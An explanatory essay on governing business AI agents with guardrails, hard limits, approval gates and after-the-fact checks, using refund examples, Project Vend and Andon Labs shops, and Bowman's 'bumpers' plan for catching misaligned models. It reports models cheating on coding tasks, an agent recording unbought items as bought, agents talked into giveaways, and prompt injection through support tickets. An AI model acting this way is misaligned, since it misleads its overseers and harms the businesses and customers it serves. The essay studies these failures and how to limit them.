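# Governing automated business systems with guardrails

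## What does it mean to govern an agent with guardrails?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Companies now use agents to answer customers, process invoices, update records and write code. Governing an agent with guardrails means setting limits on its actions before it starts, having software enforce those limits while it runs, and letting it act within them without asking anyone. Two older alternatives are to have a person approve every action, or to write a conventional program that does only what its programmer foresaw.

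People disagree about where ordinary software ends and an agent begins. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges this and instead lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps. For governance, the useful question is who picks the steps, and Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses that to separate workflows from agents. In a workflow, a programmer sets the path in code and the model fills in parts of it, while in an agent the model directs its own process. A conventional refund program might check that the order is less than 90 days old and that the warehouse has scanned the return, then pay. An auditor can read every branch of that program before it goes live. An agent with the same job might read the complaint, look up the order, notice an earlier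 complaint, ask for a photograph and then refund half, and it might handle the same complaint differently the next day.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains why nobody can list these actions beforehand. The model selects its actions, their order and their number only while it is running, and its choices vary from run to run. What it reads early on also affects what it does later. The paper reports tasks that took anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands. Testers therefore have no single behaviour to verify before launch. The faults that companies fear also often lie in a combination of steps. Reading a customer database and sending an email are each harmless, but an agent that does the first and then the second may leak data.

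Companies put up with this because fixed programs handle exceptions badly. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends agents for work that has been hard to automate with rules, and gives refund approval as an example.

### One refund, from request to audit

For example, a customer-service agent at an online shop might read orders, issue refunds and send email. It does each of these by making a tool call, which is a request to another program, such as "refund $80 on this order". A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the $80 back. A limit could act at five places between that message and the end of the case.

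The shop sets its agent's access rights before any conversation starts. The agent uses a key to reach the payment system, and whoever creates the key decides what the agent can do there. *Restricted API keys*, documentation from the payments company Stripe, describes keys that the account holder can set to read, write or none for each kind of resource, and recommends them especially for AI agents. The shop's agent has to issue refunds but doesn't need to send payouts, so its key should not allow payouts. Engineers use the term least privilege for giving an agent only the access its task requires.

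Next is the prompt, the text the model works from. In it, the company can instruct the agent to refund damaged goods up to $500 and refuse refunds on orders older than 90 days. The model receives these instructions along with the customer's message, and it cannot reliably distinguish them from instructions an attacker has planted in a message or document. Security engineers call this prompt injection.

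To issue a refund, the model has to send a tool call, which software between the agent and the refund tool can inspect and block. The Amazon Web Services post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* puts the main control at this point because the model can affect the outside world only through such requests. It gives a similar example of a retailer's agent that, without controls, could exceed its refund limit or look up one customer's data while serving another.

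The payment system has its own limits, which predate agents and weren't designed for them. A shop can make several partial refunds on one charge, but the total cannot exceed the original amount, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. Stripe's reference for programmers also specifies that the money goes back to the card that paid. If the request names the right charge, the model cannot refund more than the customer paid on it or send the money to a stranger's card. But if the model names another customer's charge by mistake, the refund goes to that customer's card and can be as large as the amount that customer paid.

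The audit comes last, when a person or a program reads the log. Kaptein and colleagues separate checks made before an action from checks made after it, and only the earlier kind can prevent a violation. A later check can record the violation and raise an alert. Sometimes a company can only check afterward, for instance when an outside supplier runs the agent and shares its logs but provides no way to intercept a request.

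### Five things that people call guardrails

People use the word "guardrail" loosely. OpenAI's guide applies it to filters for off-topic questions, detectors of malicious prompts, risk ratings for tools, lists of banned terms and checks that an answer suits the brand. IMDA uses it for mechanisms that monitor and constrain an agent before, during or after it acts, and treats access controls and human approvals separately. CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source software, lists guardrails, safety nets and manual review as different mechanisms in *The autonomous enterprise and the four pillars of platform control* (2026), which is closer to what the refund needs. Five mechanisms need separate names because they fail in different ways.

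An *instruction* is a rule written in the agent's prompt. The model usually follows it but can break it. Kaptein and colleagues describe instructions as shifting probabilities, so that bad sequences of actions become rarer but nothing stops one if the model proposes it. Instructions are still useful because they can cover matters that a simple rule cannot, such as asking for a photograph when the damage sounds doubtful.

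A *hard limit* is one that software outside the model enforces, so the agent cannot ignore it. If the refund tool rejects anything above $500, a refund of $501 does not happen, whatever the customer wrote or the model concluded. IMDA advises companies to prefer hard limits to prompts. However, a hard limit covers only requests that pass through the checkpoint, and Kaptein and colleagues concede that an agent able to write and run its own code might find a way round it. A hard limit can also fail when the facts it checks are wrong. One of AWS's sample rules blocks refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but takes that date from the inputs to the tool call. If the model fills in a wrong date, a late refund can pass unless something else compares the date with the order record. A cap also doesn't stop undeserved refunds that fall below it. Suppose the customer complained about a kettle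 and the agent also refunds a toaster from the same order. The toaster refund is overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised, but the $500 cap would allow it.

A *gate* is a point at which the agent must stop until a person or another system approves. Passing the decision to a person is called escalation. OpenAI's guide suggests human oversight for large refunds, cancelled orders and payments until confidence in the agent grows. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* is stricter about agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools, and tells developers to let users confirm every operation, including reads. A working gate blocks any action that hasn't been approved, but it can't guarantee that the person approving it has looked at it. People tend to pay less attention as routine requests pile up, which is known as approval fatigue. The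 gate may also come too late in the sequence. A supervisor who approves the agent's email to the kettle customer may not notice that the order history in it came from someone else's account.

A *bumper* is a check that detects a fault after it has arisen and triggers a correction before serious harm. In the shop, a program might suspend the agent's key at the third refund to one customer, after two have already gone out. A bumper can keep a small loss from becoming a large one if it detects the fault and acts quickly enough, but it cannot guarantee that no loss occurs. Some products sold as guardrails work partly this way. In OpenAI's software kit for agents, by default, the agent starts working while the checks run alongside it and raise an error if they find a breach.

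There is also the *written company policy*, such as the handbook page on who may have a refund. An executive at Basware, a finance software company, writes in TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy* that a boundary which exists only in a policy document "means nothing". Scott makes a similar case in *Static AI Policy Is No Longer Enough*, written for Workday, another software vendor. They are right that a policy alone cannot stop an agent. But the policy is where the company decides what it has authorised, and without that decision nobody can judge whether a hard limit is set correctly.

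In the strict sense, a *guardrail* is a limit that is set in advance and enforced while the system runs, and the agent can act within it without asking. A hard limit is the dependable way to build one. An instruction doesn't qualify because nothing enforces it, and a gate doesn't because the agent has to stop and ask. A shop would probably combine them: refunds up to $100 go through, refunds between $100 and $500 wait for a supervisor, the tool rejects anything larger, and a monitor suspends the agent if the day's total jumps. A buyer who hears that a product "has guardrails" still has to find out which of these controls it has.

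### Errors and their size

Any of these checks, whether by a guardrail or a reviewer, can stop a harmless, authorised action (a false block) or let through a harmful or unauthorised one (a missed danger). AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains an example of a false block. It states that refunds are limited to "$500 or less", but its code permits only amounts below $500, so a customer owed exactly $500 would be refused. Kaptein and colleagues describe a missed danger in which a customer-service agent follows instructions planted in a support ticket and discloses account data. Access rights do not prevent this because the agent is allowed to read tickets and answer queries.

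The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions stopped, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous ones let through. Because the two rates are shares of different groups, a check with a low false-positive rate can still stop more harmless actions than dangerous ones. If 50 of 10,000 refund requests are fraudulent, a check with a false-positive rate of 1% would stop about 100 honest requests, twice the total number of fraudulent ones.

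How much an error matters depends partly on the blast radius, the most damage that one wrong action or one compromised agent could do. Stripe warns that whoever obtains a key can do anything the key allows, which may include issuing refunds, reading customer data, changing where payouts go and transferring funds. A key that permits only refunds prevents the other actions, but the losses from refunds can still be large. A cap of $500 per refund does not limit the number of refunds, and 400 of them in one night could cost the shop $200,000. A $2,000 cap on total daily refunds would limit the loss to that amount per day.

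Reversibility, meaning whether and how easily someone can undo an action, matters as much. According to Stripe's *List all refunds*, a shop can cancel a refund only while it is waiting for the customer to act, and only some payment methods enter that state. The shop therefore can't cancel an ordinary card refund that has gone through, and would have to ask the customer for the money. IMDA draws the same contrast between a meeting, which an agent can reschedule, and an email to someone outside the company.

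### The claim, in a strong and a weak form

The weak case for guardrails is that limits reduce harm with acceptable drawbacks. The strong case is that good limits increase useful autonomy, because the company can let an agent do more worthwhile work without asking than it would otherwise allow.

The strong claim for guardrails is that narrowing an agent's action-space lets a company give it more autonomy. IMDA uses "action-space" for the range of things an agent's tools and permissions let it do, and "autonomy" for the degree to which it decides how to act. A refund cap, taken alone, only reduces what an agent can do. But without a cap, few companies would let the agent issue refunds unattended. They would have it recommend refunds for staff to issue.

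Kaptein and colleagues give the trade-off a mathematical form, which in simplified notation is:

maximise E[U] subject to E[V] ≤ B

Here U is the total value of the tasks that the company's agents complete, V is roughly the number of tasks that end in a breach of policy, E denotes an expected value, and B is the expected amount of violation that the company will tolerate. Blocking every task reduces both V and U to zero. In these terms, the weak claim is that adding limits lowers E[V] without reducing U too much, and the strong claim is that the right limits let a company reach a higher E[U] for the same B. A limit could easily satisfy the weak claim but not the strong one, by preventing losses while leaving staff with as much work as before. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it defines the question but does not answer it. Two of its three authors also list a company,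 Kyvvu, as an affiliation.

The strong form is common in business writing in 2026, much of it from firms with something to sell. AWS, which offers software for checking tool calls, promises a "safety envelope within which the agent can operate freely". Grazitti Interactive, a vendor, claims in its blog post *Freedom with Foresight* (2026) that organisations which invest early in governance scale faster. The Basware executive proposes that agents gain authority as evidence of their accuracy builds up, and lose it when accuracy falls. Neither his column nor the AWS post compares the output of agents with and without such limits. Salesforce, which sells agents, warns that too much control reduces them to "glorified chatbots".

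An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine is closer to the weak form, calling for boundaries tight enough to prevent a disaster but loose enough for agents to be useful. It cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of respondents expected their companies to be using agents at least moderately by 2027, while 21% said they had mature governance for them. Those figures show that companies expect to need controls, but not whether controls let agents do more. *The No Regrets AI Investment Agenda*, from the analyst firm Forrester, questions the premise that autonomy is desirable in itself and observes that most of the value AI now generates comes from tightly scoped uses. That could encourage supporters of guardrails, though narrow tasks may simply be easier.

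## Why would a limit let an agent do more?

A limit lets an agent do more only if the company responds by giving it work the company would otherwise have kept. Managers faced the same decision with employees long before software agents existed, and their answers, along with those of economists, help show when a limit leads a company to delegate more.

### Brakes and boundaries

In the *Harvard Business Review* article *Control in an Age of Empowerment*, Simons (1995) asked how a company can let employees act on their own ideas without one of them ruining the business. He had in mind recent cases like that of Kidder, Peabody, an investment bank that had lost $350 million after a trader allegedly booked profits that didn't exist.

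The older approach was to tell people how to do their jobs and watch them closely. Simons thought that rule books discouraged the initiative that companies wanted. He proposed telling employees what *not* to do and leaving the rest to them. He called such prohibitions a boundary system and compared them to the brakes on a racing car, arguing that "the fastest companies need the best brakes". A driver with poor brakes has to go slowly down the straight to be able to take the corner at the end.

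One of his examples is a construction company with more than 25 offices, whose project managers make multimillion-dollar decisions far from headquarters. The company forbids them to work in countries where business requires bribes. It also keeps a "turkey list" of unprofitable kinds of project, such as sewage plants, and revises the list as it learns. Senior managers also set profit plans and hold regular meetings about projects, but the boundaries let headquarters leave many decisions to people it rarely sees.

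A refund cap is a boundary in this sense. It leaves the agent to decide whether to ask for a photograph, whether to believe the customer and how much of the price to return.

Simons supports his argument with cases he selected, and he doesn't compare them with similar companies that lacked boundaries. For example, he says a list of business opportunities to avoid contributed to 133 consecutive quarters of double-digit earnings growth at Automatic Data Processing, but he doesn't try to separate the list's effect from that of everything else the company did. His boundaries also rely on punishment. He describes companies that fire a manager over $50 on an expense report so that everyone else takes note. A language model has no job to lose, so software has to enforce the boundary.

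Simons thought detailed procedures and constant surveillance still suited some workplaces, such as assembly lines, casinos and nuclear plants. They may also suit a refund desk that, like a casino, pays out money a thousand times a day.

### Choosing within an interval

Economists call this the delegation problem. A principal hands a decision to an agent, who can be anyone acting on the principal's behalf. The agent knows more than the principal about the case at hand but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström laid the foundations in work that includes *On The Theory of Delegation*. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) study a principal who can't promise payments that depend on the agent's decision, an assumption that suits software because pay doesn't motivate it. The principal can only choose a set of permitted decisions and let the agent take whichever it prefers.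 Alonso and Matouschek show that when the two sides' preferences are close enough, the best set is an interval, meaning every decision between a lower and an upper limit.

In a simple model, the fair refund on a complaint is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. The agent has read the complaint and knows the fair amount, which the company does not know. The company wants to pay exactly that amount, but the agent wants to pay *b* dollars more. The company's loss is the square of the difference between the payment and the fair amount, so an error of $20 counts four times as much as an error of $10.

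If the agent chooses freely, every refund is *b* dollars too high and the average loss is b². If the company ignores the agent and pays everyone $50, the average loss is 100²/12, or about 833. With a ceiling, the agent pays the amount it prefers or the ceiling, whichever is lower. The best ceiling equals the average fair refund among the customers it affects, which is 100 − b. The average loss is then b² − b³/75, for *b* up to 50.

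| Agent's leniency (*b*) | Loss with free choice | Loss with a flat $50 | Best ceiling | Loss with that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | 833 | $90 | 87 |
| $30 | 900 | 833 | $70 | 540 |
| $50 | 2,500 | 833 | $50 | 833 |

When the agent is only $10 too generous, the company would let it choose freely even if it couldn't set a ceiling, because a loss of 100 is far better than a loss of 833. Adding the ceiling reduces the loss a little and takes away some of the agent's discretion, which fits the weak claim for guardrails.

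At a leniency of $30, free choice is now worse than a flat payment, so a company with only those two options would pay everyone $50 and give the agent nothing to decide. If the company can set a $70 ceiling, it does better by letting the agent choose below it. Customers owed less than $40 get whatever the agent thinks right, and everyone else gets $70. The limit therefore increases the agent's freedom, which is the strong claim. At a leniency of $50, the ceiling no longer helps because the agent would always pay the maximum. In this model, the strong claim holds only when leniency is between about $29 and $50. Below that range, the company would let the agent choose even without a ceiling, and above it, the company should give the agent no choice.

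A $70 ceiling also means that a customer who deserves $95 gets $25 too little. Armstrong's *Delegation and Discretion* (1995) considers a principal whose agent may have different tastes. Limits restrain an untrustworthy agent, but they also keep a trustworthy one from making some good decisions. A company that installs a new model is in much the same position as this principal.

The theory only partly fits language models. It assumes an agent that knows the right answer but is consistently biased in one direction. A model can also misread the complaint, forget the rules or follow instructions planted by a stranger. A ceiling reduces the damage from those failures too, but the theory doesn't cover where to set it for an agent that fails in so many ways.

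### A day's refunds

Rare, expensive errors give a company a more practical reason to limit its agent. Suppose the online shop's agent makes 1,000 refunds a day and saves the shop $2,200 a day in staff time. Its ordinary errors, such as refunding a toaster when only the kettle was broken, cost $400 a day. The shop also supplies hotels, and in one refund out of 10,000 the agent returns the full $20,000 for a hotel's order when only one item was faulty. That happens about once every ten days, so it costs an average of $2,000 a day. Without a limit, the agent's errors cost $2,400 a day in total, and the shop loses $200 a day by using it.

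Reviewing every refund doesn't help, because a review costs $3 and the agent saves only $2.20 per refund. On 1,000 refunds, the shop would spend $3,000 on reviews to save $2,200. If these were the only two choices, the shop should not use the agent.

Now suppose the refund tool lets the agent issue refunds up to $500 and sends anything larger to a person. If 3% of refunds are above the cap, staff review 30 a day, which costs $90.

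| Arrangement | Saving | Ordinary errors | Large errors, on average | Review | Daily result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $2,200 | −$400 | −$2,000 | $0 | −$200 |
| Review of every refund, all errors caught | $2,200 | $0 | $0 | −$3,000 | −$800 |
| Cap, all large errors caught | $2,200 | −$400 | $0 | −$90 | +$1,710 |
| Cap, half of large errors caught | $2,200 | −$400 | −$1,000 | −$90 | +$710 |

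With the cap, the agent makes 970 refunds a day without asking, whereas a sensible shop with no cap would allow none. Reviewers need to catch only about 15% of the large errors for the shop to break even.

The numbers depend on two assumptions. The first is that the rare error is expensive enough to stop the shop from using the agent without a cap. If the error cost $2,000 instead of $20,000, the agent would earn the shop $1,600 a day with no cap and at most $1,710 with one. The cap would still be worth having, but the shop would use the agent without it. The second assumption is that dangerous actions look different from harmless ones. The cap works because every $20,000 error is among the 30 refunds that staff review. If the rare $20,000 loss came instead from emailing a customer's account history to a stranger while making a $12 refund, the reviewers would never see it, and the shop would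 lose $290 a day, including $90 for reviews that didn't prevent the loss.

The averages also hide how much results vary from day to day. On about nine days in ten, the agent with no cap makes the shop $1,800, and on the tenth it loses $18,200. A week's trial has a roughly even chance of containing no large error and so looking like a success. A cautious manager may therefore refuse to start, because 7,000 refunds are too few to estimate a 1-in-10,000 risk. With a cap, the decision depends less on knowing that risk.

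The shop could also have the tool reject large refunds outright. That would save the $90, but up to 30 honest customers a day would not get their refunds. The shop would need to work out the size of the cap separately, since a lower cap catches smaller errors but sends more refunds to staff.

A cap on each refund doesn't limit the number of refunds, so an agent could return the hotel's $20,000 in 41 partial refunds of about $488, and none of them would reach a reviewer. A customer might also find wording that gets the agent to refund $450 and post it online. If 300 people copied it in a day, the shop would lose $135,000 without a single refund above the cap.

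The shop therefore needs limits on totals as well. A limit per order would stop the refund split into 41 parts, and a daily limit would cap the loss from the 300 copied messages. If the agent's unattended refunds normally come to $25,000 a day, the tool could stop them at $35,000 and pass the rest to staff. The copied messages could then cost no more than $35,000 that day, however many people sent them. Honest customers would have to wait for a person once refunds reached the daily limit, and the shop would have to raise that limit for the returns that follow Christmas.

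### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had an AI agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In this first phase of Project Vend, the shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7, was nicknamed Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

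The shop lost money. When employees began ordering metal cubes, Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when it bought a lot of cubes that it would sell for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into discounts, and it gave some things away, including a tungsten cube. An employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. For a while, it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and it passed up $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online.

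A hard limit in the checkout that rejected any price below cost would have prevented the losses on the cubes, but it would not have led the agent to sell the Irn-Bru.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that went much better. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and Claudius opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic says forced procedures were among the changes that helped most. It now prompted Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a customer's request for a new product. Prices and delivery times tended to increase, but both became more realistic. Claudius could also now see what it had paid for each item in stock and send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered.

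Few of these changes were guardrails in the strict sense, so they support guardrails less than they appear to. The procedure was an instruction, the cost data gave Claudius information without restricting it, and the payment link was a tool it could use to protect itself. Anthropic added no sophisticated new defences against manipulation. The clearest hard limit was that Claudius still could not pay suppliers, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. That amounts to a gate on all its buying, which guardrails are supposed to make unnecessary.

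The success of the procedures also poses a problem for Simons's view that rules about what to do discourage initiative. Claudius showed plenty of initiative in the first phase, but it led the agent to sell tungsten below cost. For an agent like that, a checklist may be more useful than a long list of prohibitions.

We can't tell how much the procedures contributed, because much else changed between the two phases. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote the instructions and improved the web search. It added a second agent to handle custom merchandise, much of which sold at a decent profit. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine that made it much easier to profit from the cubes. The customers had also begun to tire of haggling. Anthropic kept changing the setup throughout and acknowledges that the phases aren't cleanly separated. To isolate the effect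 of the procedures, it would have to run two shops with the same model, tools and customers and give only one the procedures.

### The agent that managed the agent

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. Cash was in effect an approval gate run by a model. After Anthropic added Cash, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items.

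Cash was less strict than those figures suggest, approving requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have made money in spite of its CEO, and notes that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots.

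Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, their leniency resembles the consistent bias that delegation theory assumes, and limiting one form of generosity may lead to another. If a shop caps refunds, for example, its agent might hand out vouchers instead. The limit would have to cover everything of value that the agent can give away.

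Simons saw people react to controls in a similar way. The retailer Nordstrom measured its salespeople by sales per hour, and some employees claimed that supervisors pressed them to report fewer hours. Nordstrom paid more than $15 million to settle the claims.

Some of Claudius's other mistakes would have been hard to anticipate and prohibit. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price agreed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When an employee reported a theft, Claudius tried to hire them as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In that case, a general limit would have worked better than a specific prohibition, because an agent that has no way to hire or pay anyone can only make an offer.

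Anthropic then handed control of Claudius to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested the setups from both phases. Anthropic says the reporters found creative ways to get free goods, but gives no figures for either setup. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeats an account in which the machine went bankrupt after reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) also describes the manipulation as quick. The trial shows that instructions offer little protection against customers who set out to defeat them. Both setups faced the same newsroom, so separate results for each could have properly tested the phase-two changes.

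### Shops and cafés in 2026

Since then, Andon Labs has moved from a fridge to a shop in San Francisco. Andon Market opened in April 2026 under an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude models and started with $100,000. Luna decides what to sell and how much to charge, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It handles the banking, the accounts and the staff rota too.

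The shop has not made a profit. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), it had just over $60,000 left after five months, with revenue of about $20,000 and an AI bill of about the same amount. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months, but that figure may be money left, misreported as a loss. Neither report should be taken as a full set of accounts. Rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. If etailment's figures include both the rent and the AI bill, they leave almost nothing for wages and stock, so Andon Labs probably pays some costs separately.

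Luna's controls mostly work after the fact. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a system that continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its prompt and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule, so that staff can step in. The article calls this a guardrail, although it responds to violations more than it prevents them. According to etailment, Andon Labs has had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law.

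Luna has also failed to follow its own rules. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it while one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for policies, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. A policy that exists only in an agent's notes is even weaker than an instruction in its prompt, because the agent may never reread it.

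Like Claudius, Luna erred mostly on the side of kindness. Entrepreneur reports that it approved every request for time off, including some at short notice that left nobody to open the shop. A guardrail could plausibly increase Luna's autonomy here. Scheduling software could reject any request that leaves a shift empty, and Luna could go on granting the others without supervision. A limit would do less for Luna's pricing. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25, but customers can decline to buy it. A price ceiling would correct that mistake, but someone would first have to do Luna's job of working out the right price.

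The café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in mid-April shows how small errors add up. Its manager is Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A spending cap high enough for a café to function would have allowed both orders. *Meet Mona* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reports that by early May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. The budget was useful because it kept the total loss small, but it didn't make Mona better at buying food.

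Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, is much more positive about the vending machines. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he doubts people could now do much better than the agent running the one at Anthropic. He finds shops and cafés messier because they involve contractors, staff and city regulators. That would fit the idea that agents can work alone when they have fewer possible actions. But a vending machine is also an easier business to run, and by the end of 2025 its agent had been through several rounds of improvement. Petersson also has an interest in the result, since his company builds these systems.

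*Fortune* magazine held its own trial with about 25 of its journalists, in which Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, had to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, resisting the kind of pressure that Claudius had given in to at the *Wall Street Journal*. But it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests came in at once, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before. The task and customers were different, and Lichtenberg doesn't say what limits Vendo had, so the improvement could have come from a better model, better controls or both.

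These businesses show that agents with loose controls make expensive mistakes, and they suggest which limits might have prevented some of those mistakes. But none was compared with an otherwise identical business that ran without limits, so we can't conclude that adding those limits would have let Andon Labs leave the agents alone for longer.

### Risk compensation

Some economists would expect any safety measure to lose part of its benefit, because people who feel protected take more risks. In 1975, Sam Peltzman examined the safety equipment that American regulators had required in cars and concluded that it had not reduced road deaths overall. He argued that drivers responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, and that additional pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside the cars. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect.

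Later research gives less reason for pessimism. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied US seat-belt laws and found that wearing belts reduced total road deaths, although by less than the government had assumed. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. People may compensate for some protections and not others, so the effect needs to be measured each time.

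With AI agents, the company is the most likely to respond to a limit by taking more risk. A manager who has seen a cap work for six months may raise it, give the agent another tool or assign fewer people to review. One remark in Project Vend faintly suggests that an agent can do something similar. When a colleague told Claudius that it had no authority to hire a guard, it replied that the CEO would have to approve the hire anyway. This proves very little, but an agent that leaves the checking to someone else might make more careless proposals. None of the accounts of these shops measures whether the agents or their owners took more risks once they had controls.

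A stronger reply is that supporters of guardrails *want* companies to compensate by giving their agents more to do. In the refund example, suppose that reviewers catch half of the large errors and the shop responds by having the agent handle twice as many refunds. Large errors then cost $2,000 a day, the same as with no cap and half as many refunds. But the shop now gains $1,420 a day instead of losing $200. Peltzman's drivers also got something in return for the extra risk, such as a quicker journey.

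Whether that is acceptable depends on who is harmed by the errors. The shop bears the cost of its own mistaken refunds, so it has good reason to count them correctly. If the agent leaks account data, customers bear much of the harm, as Peltzman argued pedestrians did. Doubling the agent's work could then leave the shop better off and its customers no safer than before the controls.

Compensation is also dangerous when the company overestimates its protection. If reviewers stop paying attention and catch only one large error in ten, the shop loses $90 a day at the original volume and $180 at twice the volume, while its managers still believe the system is profitable. Hard limits have an advantage here because, unlike a reviewer's attention, a daily total of $35,000 stays the same until someone changes it. The company can require a second person to approve any increase, and can check the recent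 error rate first.

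## What are bumpers, and when is catching mistakes enough?

Guardrails are hard to set for faults nobody foresees, such as the onion contract in Project Vend, so a company also needs bumpers to catch the ones that get through. The term comes from an essay about training AI models, and not all of the essay applies to a business.

### Bowman's loop

Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, set out the idea in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). A child bowling for the first time will almost certainly roll the ball into a gutter, but with bumpers along the gutters the same throw will hit a few pins. Bowman applies the idea to what he calls early AGI systems, models with the abilities of a human expert in at least some important fields. Such a model might be misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions, and might then sabotage the research they give it. Bowman doubts that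 anyone will understand alignment well enough, soon enough, to get the training right the first time, so he wants developers to put their effort into catching a bad result and trying again.

His plan has seven steps. The developer starts with a model already trained on a large body of data and fine-tunes it to be helpful, harmless and honest. At several points along the way, the developer audits the model with many methods at once, including studying its internal workings and prompting it in unusual ways. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks quickly for the approximate cause, rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary and tries again. The developer repeats this until the model seems well aligned, or changes plans if the model keeps failing in the same way. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model and goes back to looking for a cause if a serious warning sign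 appears.

Anthropic had already gone through a small version of this loop. Partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks by finding ways to score well without doing the work. Anthropic adjusted the training to reduce the cheating but did not eliminate it. Bowman concedes that the released model could still be frustrating to use as a coding agent because it took similar shortcuts.

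The plan depends on the hypothesis that the warning signs are fairly likely to stop after a reasonably small number of attempts, and that if they stop, the model is very likely to be aligned. Bowman is not certain of either part. A developer can observe whether the warnings stop, but can't directly observe why. The model may be aligned, or the checks may be unable to detect what is wrong with it.

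A shop that rents its model from an AI company can't rewind the training, but it can restore last week's prompt, return to an earlier version of the model or take away a tool. Most of Bowman's checks also come before release, when a fault in the model may not yet have harmed anyone, whereas the shop's monitor can often check refunds only after they have gone out. The bowling image is a little misleading here too, because a bumper in a bowling alley is a physical barrier, which makes it more like a hard limit. The shop can still use the cycle of checking, diagnosing and correcting, and it has the same difficulty knowing what it means when the warnings stop.

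### Six checks that miss the same faults

Bowman expects "a half-dozen or so bumpers" to be enough together, though he doesn't expect any single method to be reliable enough, because he thinks no model at this level of ability could get past all of them at once. Anthropic's essay gives no detection rates, but a simple calculation shows how much their combined reliability depends on the checks being independent.

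Suppose each check catches 60% of faults and misses 40%. If the checks are independent, a fault that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next, so six checks together miss 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%, of faults. Now suppose 10% of faults are of a kind that none of the six can detect. Each check still catches 60% of all faults, or two-thirds of the detectable ones, but the six together now miss about 10% of all faults, and adding more checks of the same sort barely helps.

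| Number of checks | Faults missed if checks are independent | Faults missed if 10% are undetectable by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 20% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 13.3% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| 12 | 0.002% | 10.0% |

The first row is the same in both columns, so a company that measures its checks one at a time can't tell which column describes it. It has to test them together on the same faults and see which faults they all miss. A seventh check that worked differently and caught 60% of the faults the others can't detect would reduce the share missed from 10% to about 4%.

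Checks can share a weakness that nobody has noticed. In a later talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) described the six months Anthropic spent assessing whether its model Claude Opus 4 could cause a catastrophe through sabotage. The team identified nine routes to catastrophic harm and asked what would prevent each. A problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking mattered for two or three of the nine routes. Anthropic had also hoped to make three largely independent arguments: that the model wasn't capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it had no intention of it, and that staff would notice and stop any attempt. Bowman said this "doesn't quite work" for current models. The team instead defended a few dozen smaller claims and concluded that the risk was very low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the work and agreed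 with that conclusion, though it disputed some details.

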